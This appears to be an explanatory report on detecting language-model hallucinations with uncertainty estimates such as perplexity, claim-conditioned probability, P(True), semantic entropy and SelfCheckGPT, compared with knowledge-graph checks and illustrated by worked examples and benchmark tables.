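# Uncertainty estimation as a hallucination detector for language models, and its combination with knowledge-graph checks

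## What are hallucinations, uncertainty estimates and knowledge graphs?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output reads fluently whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. Methods for detecting hallucinations fall into two broad families. Uncertainty estimation uses only the model, computing a number from its outputs or internal workings that should be higher when the answer is less reliable. Evidence-based checks compare the statement with an outside source, such as a collection of documents or a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between entities. Wikidata, which volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, is a well-known knowledge graph.

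An example shows how the two differ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

An uncertainty detector can flag this without any record of birthdays, because three tries gave three different dates. A knowledge-graph check would take a single answer, say 3 July, and compare it with the date the graph holds for Kalai. If the graph lists a day in autumn, it contradicts the answer. If it lists no birthday, which is quite possible for a computer scientist who is not a celebrity, the check returns "not found" and doesn't establish whether the answer is right. If DeepSeek-V3 had answered 3 July all three times,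 the uncertainty detector could not have distinguished the repeated guess from knowledge.

### How a model writes an answer

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole response is therefore a product, which Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write in compact form:

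p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The software usually chooses the next token partly by chance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as a weighted random choice, and a setting called temperature controls the weights. The software raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At temperature 1, two draws match with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the same question gets a different continuation most of the time. Temperature 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, and two draws match half the time. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

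Runs of the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0, which should make them identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the cause to server load. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so other users' requests can slightly change the probabilities used to generate an answer.

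Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities change from run to run on four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using exam questions in batches of 2 to 16. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 changed far less. An uncertainty estimate built on token probabilities therefore contains some noise, which is largest where the model is uncertain.

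### What counts as a hallucination

An output can lack support without being false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but the document contradicts it. This is an intrinsic hallucination, an output that is not supported by the text supplied with the question. An extrinsic hallucination lacks support in outside knowledge, as with the invented birthdays.

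Definitions of "outside knowledge" differ. Bang and colleagues define it as the model's training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games after Paris has held them. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) presents an older distinction that defines both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations relative to the source document. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output adds something the source cannot confirm, even if the addition is true.

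A knowledge graph records facts about the world rather than the contents of a model's training data, so it cannot be used for the training-data test. A check against an up-to-date graph would mark Tokyo as wrong. It would also pass "Paris" in the Mars example, because Paris is correct. Graph checks therefore suit extrinsic hallucinations in the sense of claims that conflict with known facts, but they can miss intrinsic ones.

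A confabulation is a hallucination that changes arbitrarily when a model is asked the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* with a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given the same prompt, the model sometimes correctly names the KRAS G12C mutation and sometimes incorrectly names G12D. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data.

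A confident error is a false answer that the model assigns high probability or repeats across samples. *HACK* (2025) found that when models hallucinated despite having the right knowledge, they did so with high certainty in 9% to 43% of cases.

Researchers do not agree on how to define any of these terms. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) reviews how far they disagree about "hallucination". It collects the 91 text-based papers with that word in the title from five leading machine-learning and language conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorts them by definition.

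| What the paper counts as a hallucination | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% |
| A confident error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to the supplied text | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

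The percentages are approximate, because sorting papers this way takes judgment. For instance, the review classifies *HalluLens* as using the "any factual error" definition, although Bang and colleagues argue at length that hallucination and factual error are different. But no definition would have a clear majority even if many such papers were reclassified.

Kim and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, so that a model which outputs "I don't know" has not hallucinated. They then divide the confident errors with a rephrasing test. If some paraphrase, instruction or sampling setting brings out the correct answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, they call it a "confabulation", and here the terms collide. The sotorasib answers, a textbook confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues, would be a semantic illusion under this scheme, since some attempts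 come out right. (Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers.)

The choice of definition changes what a detector has to find. Kim and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other factual questions. Errors that persisted through every rephrasing made up 36% of the wrong answers. When the test included one more instruction, allowing the model to reply "I don't know", that share fell to 4% and the share of expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, with the same models and questions. Two papers can therefore report quite different success rates for the same detector only because they labelled different things as hallucinations.

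### Two reasons for an unsure model

A model's probabilities can spread over many answers because it lacks the relevant knowledge. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. Birthdays are a good example, because a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like these, a model after its initial training should hallucinate at a rate of roughly at least the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least 20%.

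Probabilities can also spread because several answers are acceptable, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of further data will push a forecast of heads beyond 50%. In question answering, this uncertainty usually comes from ambiguous or open-ended requests. A model that knows all of Jane Austen's novels may well answer *Emma* the first time it is asked to name one and *Persuasion* the next, and both answers are correct.

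Only epistemic uncertainty is a warning of error, and most uncertainty estimates do not separate it from aleatoric uncertainty. They treat *Emma* and *Persuasion* as disagreeing answers, just as they treat 3 July and 15 June. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a proof that estimates based on consistency between answers are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. It also cites experiments in which such estimates did little better than chance on ambiguous questions. A detector that does well on trivia questions with one right answer may therefore do much worse on the questions people actually ask.

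### Triples, atomic claims and entailment models

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple: one fact, made of a subject, a relation and an object. In the style of Wikidata, the birthplace of Marie Curie would be

(Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw)

Model output is rarely in this form. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" holds at least three facts, and one of them could be false while the others are true. Both families of detectors therefore start by splitting longer text into atomic claims, short statements with a single checkable fact each. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 claims and scored them for uncertainty. Agnimo and colleagues use a benchmark in which one language model splits long answers into atomic claims and a second judges each claim against passages retrieved from Wikipedia, rather than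 against a graph.

An entailment model compares the meaning of a claim with that of a piece of text. It is a classifier that takes two texts and decides whether the first supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the second. This task is called natural language inference (NLI). Given "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", the model should classify "Curie was born in the nineteenth century" as supported, "Curie was born in 1901" as contradicted, and "Curie won two Nobel Prizes" as neutral.

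Uncertainty methods also use an entailment model to decide whether two sampled answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues treat answers as equivalent when each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. A faulty entailment model can therefore cause errors in both uncertainty methods and knowledge-graph checks, so their mistakes may not be independent.

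### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each answer a score, with higher scores for more suspicious answers, and flags those above a threshold. Uncertainty estimates are already scores. A knowledge-graph check instead returns a label, which has to be converted to a number. "Supported" could be 0 and "contradicted" 1, but "not found" has no obvious value.

Suppose a detector scores ten answers, four of them hallucinations (H) and six correct (C):

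| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | H | H | C | H | C | C | C | H | C | C |

With the threshold at 0.55, the detector flags five answers, three of which are hallucinations. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of all hallucinations that the detector flags, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Moving the threshold to raise one measure lowers the other. At 0.85, precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 50%. The detector catches the last hallucination, a confident error with a score of 0.30, only if the threshold is low enough to flag eight answers, four of which are correct.

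AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Four hallucinations and six correct answers make 24 pairs. The top two hallucinations each outscore all six correct answers, the one at 0.70 outscores five, and the one at 0.30 outscores two. The hallucination therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

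A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Suppose there were sixty correct answers instead of six, with the same spread of scores. AUROC and recall would not change, but at the 0.55 threshold the detector would flag 20 correct answers along with the same three hallucinations, and precision would fall from 60% to 13%.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities of error and observed error rates. If a detector is calibrated, a score of 0.70 means a 70% chance of error. The measures above don't assess this. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster. Among the days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 70%. A weaker requirement is that the average forecast should match the overall frequency of rain. The ten scores above don't meet even the weaker requirement. Their average of 0.545 predicts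 between five and six hallucinations, but there were four. Dividing every score by ten would lower the prediction to about half a hallucination but leave the AUROC at 0.79, because the ranking would not change. However, averaging the divided scores with another detector's scores would give badly skewed results.

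## How do token probabilities flag a likely error?

The uncertainty estimates that need the least extra computation use the token probabilities that the model already computed while writing. A low probability means that the model could easily have chosen a different token. These methods differ in how they combine the probabilities into one score for an answer or a claim.

### From tokens to a score

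Suppose a model answers in four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.95. The sequence probability is their product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.27

This number shrinks with every token. At 0.95 per token, a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.36 and a 100-token answer 0.006, although the model was equally sure of each word. The length-normalised log-probability removes this effect by averaging logarithms over the T tokens:

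(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

With natural logarithms, the example gives −0.324. Perplexity flips the sign and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(0.324) ≈ 1.38

A perplexity of 1 means every token had probability 1. Perplexity and the average log-probability rank answers identically, so they have the same AUROC. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses the inverse of perplexity, here 0.72, which can be read as a typical probability per token.

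All of these scores use only the tokens that the model wrote. Token entropy also uses the ones it didn't write:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If a token has probability 0.4 and its two alternatives have 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08. If it instead has sixty alternatives at 0.01 each, the entropy is 3.13. Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean an error is more likely, because the three strong candidates could be different birth years, while the sixty low-probability ones could be different ways to continue the sentence.

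### What an average hides

The four-token answer has the same perplexity as one in which every token has probability 0.72, so the score doesn't show that the uncertainty is concentrated in one place. The problem is worse in longer answers. A 20-token sentence with 19 tokens at 0.95 and one at 0.4 has a perplexity of 1.10, slightly better than the 1.11 of a sentence with every token at 0.9. If the token at 0.4 is the year in "Curie was born in 1867", the sentence with the doubtful fact gets the better score.

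One remedy is to score the answer by its worst token, using the lowest probability or the highest entropy. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that also take images, uses the maximum to catch local spikes in uncertainty. But the worst token in a long answer is often a harmless adjective. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, compared the lowest token probability with sequence probability on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The lowest token probability had the higher AUROC on Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.670 against 0.622), sequence probability had the higher one on Llama 3 8B (0.676 against 0.661), and the two were level on GPT-4o. The margins of error were around 0.05 to 0.07, so these results don't show which method is better.

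One limitation is that token probabilities don't identify the word they belong to. A surname and a linking word can have the same list of candidate probabilities, and a detector that receives only that list must give both the same score. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) reports consistent gains from also giving a trained detector the tokens.

### Separating the fact from the wording

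In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) try to separate three kinds of uncertainty, all of which lower the token probability. The first is about what to mention next, such as a graduation year or a field of study. The second is about wording, such as "art" or "painting". The third is about the fact itself, and only this kind is a reason to suspect an error.

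Their method, Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), uses an entailment model to filter out the first two kinds of doubt:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims and matches each claim to the words that express it.
2. For each of those words, the software takes the ten most likely candidates at that position, including the word itself.
3. It puts each alternative in place of the written word, and the entailment model compares the new version of the claim with the original.
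4. Alternatives that entail the original count as the same meaning. Those that contradict it count as rival versions of the same fact. The software drops neutral ones, because they begin a different kind of claim.
5. CCP is the probability of the same-meaning words divided by the probability of the same-meaning and rival words together.

Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", with these invented probabilities for the last word:

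| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "Warsaw" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warsaw | 0.40 | same meaning |
| Warszawa | 0.10 | same meaning |
| Paris | 0.10 | contradicts |
| Kraków | 0.05 | contradicts |
| 1867 | 0.35 | neutral |

CCP is (0.40 + 0.10) / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.77, higher than the raw probability of 0.40, because most of the apparent doubt was about whether to give a place or a year. The method scores a whole claim by multiplying the CCP values of its words and subtracting the product from 1. Function words such as "in" automatically count as certain.

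Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people. For the English ones, the labels came from FactScore, an automatic fact-checker that retrieves Wikipedia text and has ChatGPT judge each claim against it. The outside evidence is therefore documents, not a knowledge graph. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
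| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Sequence probability of the claim | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

CCP scored highest on every model, but its scores of 0.58 to 0.71 are modest. It also scored highest on Chinese, Arabic and Russian biographies with human labels, though it reached only 0.56 on GPT-4's Arabic text, which contained few errors. Running the entailment model added only 8% to the time needed to write and score the biographies, or 3% with a much smaller entailment model that worked equally well. This excludes the time needed to split the text into claims.

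The most relevant result for this report compares CCP with FactScore. Two people checked each of 100 claims by Vicuna 13B against Wikipedia. Measured against their labels, CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 and FactScore 0.72, so CCP did at least as well without the outside source that FactScore uses.

This result has several limitations. Only about 30 of the 100 claims were false, so each AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.05. FactScore returns a yes-or-no label, and AUROC tends to favour graded scores over such labels. Famous people are also the subjects that a model's training data covers best. According to the paper, the method is of limited use for events after the training data ends, and a model may have learned false statements. An outside source can help in both cases.

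### Asking the model about its own answer

The P(True) method has a model grade its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model a question and its own proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability of the "True" option as the next token, so it concerns the answer's correctness rather than its wording.

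Some probability usually goes to tokens other than the two options. Valentin and colleagues therefore normalise:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If a model assigns 0.60 to "True", 0.20 to "False" and 0.20 to everything else, normalising over "True" and "False" gives "True" a probability of 0.75, which is an uncertainty of 0.25. Fadeeva and colleagues skip the normalisation and use 1 − p("True") as the uncertainty, which gives 0.40. Results labelled "P(True)" in different papers may therefore not be the same quantity.

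Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped considerably on tasks with short answers, and less on tasks with long ones.

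P(True)'s performance depends heavily on the model and the task. On TriviaQA, Chauhan measured a P(True) AUROC of 0.791 for Llama 3 8B and 0.588 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sequence probability had a far lower AUROC than P(True) for Llama, but a higher one for Gemini. On the biographies, P(True) was close to guessing for three of the four English models.

A still simpler option is to have the model state a confidence figure, such as "85%", which software can read from the text without using token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on chat models, whose later training with human feedback can distort their token probabilities. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the model's own probabilities. Tian and colleagues estimated those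 probabilities from ten sampled answers because they were unavailable for many of the models. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each often improved calibration further. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4's calibration error was still 0.35 when it gave a single guess.

More recent results are mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, but 0.48 for other models. Those other models stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, so many answers share the same score. Small models do worst. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether right or wrong.

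More capable models still have this problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions where the relevant evidence was buried. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 came with a stated confidence of about 80 or more out of 100, so a threshold on stated confidence would have missed most of the errors.

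### Two single-pass methods from 2026

Most of the newer work tries to get more out of the probabilities from a single answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only one position. In a short answer, the first token with real content usually commits the model to a particular name or date, so doubt about the answer should already be visible there. They take the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, compute the entropy H, and define

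first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

The result is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. An even split between two tokens still scores 0.85, so the number is misleading if read as the probability of being right.

Gabriel and Wang tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, whose questions are about entities, many of them obscure. They compared first-token confidence with how well ten sampled answers agreed in meaning.

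| Average AUROC over three models | PopQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 |
| Agreement in meaning, ten samples | 0.839 | 0.748 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 |

The first-token score's advantage over sampling was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it's safest to treat the two methods as performing equally well. But the first-token score needs only one generated answer, compared with eleven for the sampling method. Combining the two raised AUROC by just 0.021 on average, which suggests that they largely measure the same uncertainty. The first-token score has an evident weakness when the possible answers start with the same word. A model could assign "John" a probability near 1 even if "Adams" and "Jay" were equally likely to follow. The score also offers no natural way to evaluate a paragraph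 with a dozen claims.

The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) suits longer answers. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, begin by collecting the token entropies from a set of reference answers, ideally ones known to be correct. For any entropy z, F(z) is the share of those reference tokens with entropy at or below z. A new answer's score combines its mean and its maximum:

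CES = √( F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy) )

If the mean is higher than 70% of the reference tokens and the maximum is higher than 99% of them, CES is √(0.70 × 0.99) = 0.83. "Calibrated" in the name refers to the comparison with reference answers, so this score does not mean an 83% chance of error.

Researchers compared token entropy in hallucinated and correct answers across 80 combinations of ten models and eight question sets. After they removed the difference in means, the shapes of the two distributions still differed significantly in all 80, which supports using more than the mean. The practical gain is small. In the detailed results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, CES beats perplexity on 10 of 16 tests, by at most about 0.02. Using the maximum also helps less as answers get longer. If token entropies are independent, as the paper's theory assumes, the highest entropy among 50 ordinary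 tokens is near the 98th percentile on average, so F(maximum entropy) is close to 1 for almost every long answer.

The case for CES has two further weaknesses. The researchers used the same 500 answers per test to build the reference and to measure detection. They also report that CES loses power on text shorter than about ten tokens, which includes most names and dates.

### What access each method needs

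| Method | Needed from the model | Extra work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence probability, perplexity | Probability of each written token | None |
| Token entropy | Probabilities of the alternatives at each position | None |
| CES | The same as token entropy | A set of reference answers |
| First-token confidence | The top 100 alternatives at one position | None |
| CCP | About ten alternatives for each word | Splitting into claims, entailment model |
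| P(True) | Probabilities of "True" and "False" | One more model call |
| Stated confidence | Text only | One more call, or a longer answer |

Anyone running an open model can see the probability of every possible next token, but commercial interfaces typically return only a handful of alternatives per token, or none. The usual fix for a short list is to rescale its probabilities so that they sum to one, then compute the entropy from those. *HALT* (2026) found that the top 20 tokens held 95% to 99.7% of the total probability across 12 models. Moslonka and Garnier (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, report high performance from a trained detector that uses only the top ten. For CCP, going from ten alternatives to five, the most that OpenAI's interface then returned, lowered AUROC by 0.02. Entropy can't be computed if an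 interface gives only the probability of the written token. In that case, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) switches to a reduced set of features based on the written tokens alone.

Some interfaces return no probabilities. Chauhan could get them for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stated confidence and sampling still work there. For P(True), Valentin and colleagues suggest asking the true-or-false question repeatedly and counting the replies, which takes more computation. Another workaround is to run the finished answer through an open model and use that model's probabilities, but these may be low where the first model's were high.

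Open models also expose signals from before the output stage. Agnimo and colleagues describe estimators that use attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. They also describe estimators that measure how far a model's hidden states (its intermediate numerical representations) lie from those of a reference set. A third approach trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict correctness from hidden states. Chauhan's probe on the last layer of Llama 3 8B reached an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA, below the 0.791 of P(True) for the same model. Hidden states may still hold better information about accuracy than the model's stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it tested, almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. Adjusting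 the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

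## How does disagreement between sampled answers flag a likely error?

Sampling methods put the same question to a model several times and estimate uncertainty from how much the answers disagree. They work even when the interface returns no token probabilities. They assume that the answers will agree if the model has learned the fact and vary if it hasn't. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model likely assigns a high probability to "footballer", because Messi appears so often in training data. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so repeated samples name different ones.

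Variation among sampled answers is decent evidence that a model is guessing, at least when the question has one right answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer across samples. Measuring disagreement requires no outside evidence, which researchers need only to label answers as right or wrong when they test a method.

### Semantic entropy

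Counting different wordings as different answers would overstate the disagreement. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about France's capital in three ways, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", their entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although Paris now has a probability of 0.9. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

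This lower number is the semantic entropy. The version that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024 has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
2. An entailment model groups the answers that entail each other, given the question. The software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.
3. The software adds up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescales the totals so that they sum to one.
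4. It computes the entropy over the groups C:

SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

A discrete variant replaces step 3 with the share of answers in each group, so it needs only text. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give a semantic entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Ten identical answers give 0 whether they are right or wrong, so semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

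The score also measures uncertainty about the question rather than about any one answer. In the example, an answer from the group of seven and the answer that only one sample gave both get 0.80, although the first is more likely to be right. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) therefore separates uncertainty about a question from confidence in a particular answer, and finds that confidence better predicts whether that answer is correct. The simplest measure of confidence is the share of samples that agree with the answer, which is 70% for the first answer and 10% for the second.

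Kuhn and colleagues first tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Ten answers to a TriviaQA question had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model answered incorrectly and 1.89 when it answered correctly. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

In their 2024 experiments, Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 questions from each of five sets: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. For each question, the model wrote one answer at temperature 0.1, which an automatic grader compared with a reference answer. The uncertainty score came from ten more answers, written at temperature 1.

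| Method | Average AUROC over 30 combinations |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning therefore raised the score by about 0.10. The discrete variant did about as well as the full one. The researchers tested the method on all wrong answers, including consistent errors that it can't detect, so it should do better on confabulations alone. But the models are from 2023, and the researchers withheld the background passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few errors with them.

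### SelfCheckGPT

Semantic entropy suits answers that make a single point. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of a longer text by comparing it with other texts the model wrote from the same prompt. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and sampled 20 alternative versions of each. They tried several ways to compare a sentence with the samples, including these three:

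- **Word counts.** The score depends on the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples.
- **Entailment model.** The score is the average probability that a sample contradicts the sentence. The calculation leaves out the "neutral" class.
- **Prompting.** A language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average. If 12 of the 20 samples get a "no" and the rest a "yes", the score is 0.6.

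The results use the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Random guessing scores 73% here, because that is the share of sentences that are hallucinated. The second column shows results on a harder test, finding major errors in passages that were not entirely invented.

| Method | All false sentences | Major errors in partly sound passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
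| Random guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| Average token log-probability | 83.2 | 38.9 |
| Least likely token | 87.5 | 35.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 93.4 | 53.2 |
| Prompting, with Wikipedia text instead of samples | 93.6 | 65.3 |

The last row shows a check against the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. Comparing twenty samples worked as well as this check on the first test, but much worse on the second. Many passages in the first test were invented throughout, and a model that knows nothing about a person is easy to detect when every version of the biography is different. Finding one false sentence among true ones, as in the second test, is harder, and the Wikipedia paragraph helped a lot with that.

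SelfCheckGPT also has a "not found" problem. If a sentence gives a true but minor detail, most of the other samples may not mention it. The prompting variant then treats the omission as lack of support and gives the true sentence a high hallucination score.

### Degrees of similarity

Sorting answers into groups forces a yes-or-no decision about meaning. Lin and colleagues discuss a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god. "Olympia" and "Greece" are not the same answer, but they are closer to each other than "Olympia" is to "Corinth". To keep that information, they treat the sampled answers as a network in which each link has a weight from 0 to 1 for how similar two answers are. (This network links the model's own answers. It isn't a knowledge graph and contains no outside facts.)

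One of their measures is a count of meanings that can take fractional values. W is the table of similarities, and D is a diagonal matrix holding each answer's total similarity to all the answers, including itself. The graph Laplacian is

L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

and the measure adds up max(0, 1 − λ) over its eigenvalues λ, which reflect how the network divides into clusters. Suppose "Olympia" and "Greece" have a similarity of 0.5 and neither has any similarity to "Corinth". The measure comes to 2.33 meanings. It would be 2 if the first two answers were equivalent, and 3 if they were unrelated.

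The same network gives each answer a score. *Degree* is an answer's total similarity to the others, so an answer that agrees with many others has a high degree. *Eccentricity* uses the Laplacian to place the answers as points in space. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) defines it as the spread of those points around their centre.

Kernel Language Entropy (KLE) goes back to entropy but skips the groups. Semantic entropy treats "apple" as being as different from "granny smith" as from "house", as Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, point out. KLE starts with the simpler Laplacian L = D − W and computes the heat kernel K = exp(−tL). This describes how heat would spread through the network in time t, so similar answers end up with high values. After rescaling K so that its eigenvalues sum to one, the software computes

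KLE = −Σ λ ln λ

The eigenvalues serve the same role as group probabilities in semantic entropy. One dominant eigenvalue means the answers are similar in meaning, and several large ones mean they fall into separate clusters. Nikitin and colleagues prove that KLE generalises semantic entropy, and they report better detection across 60 combinations of models and datasets.

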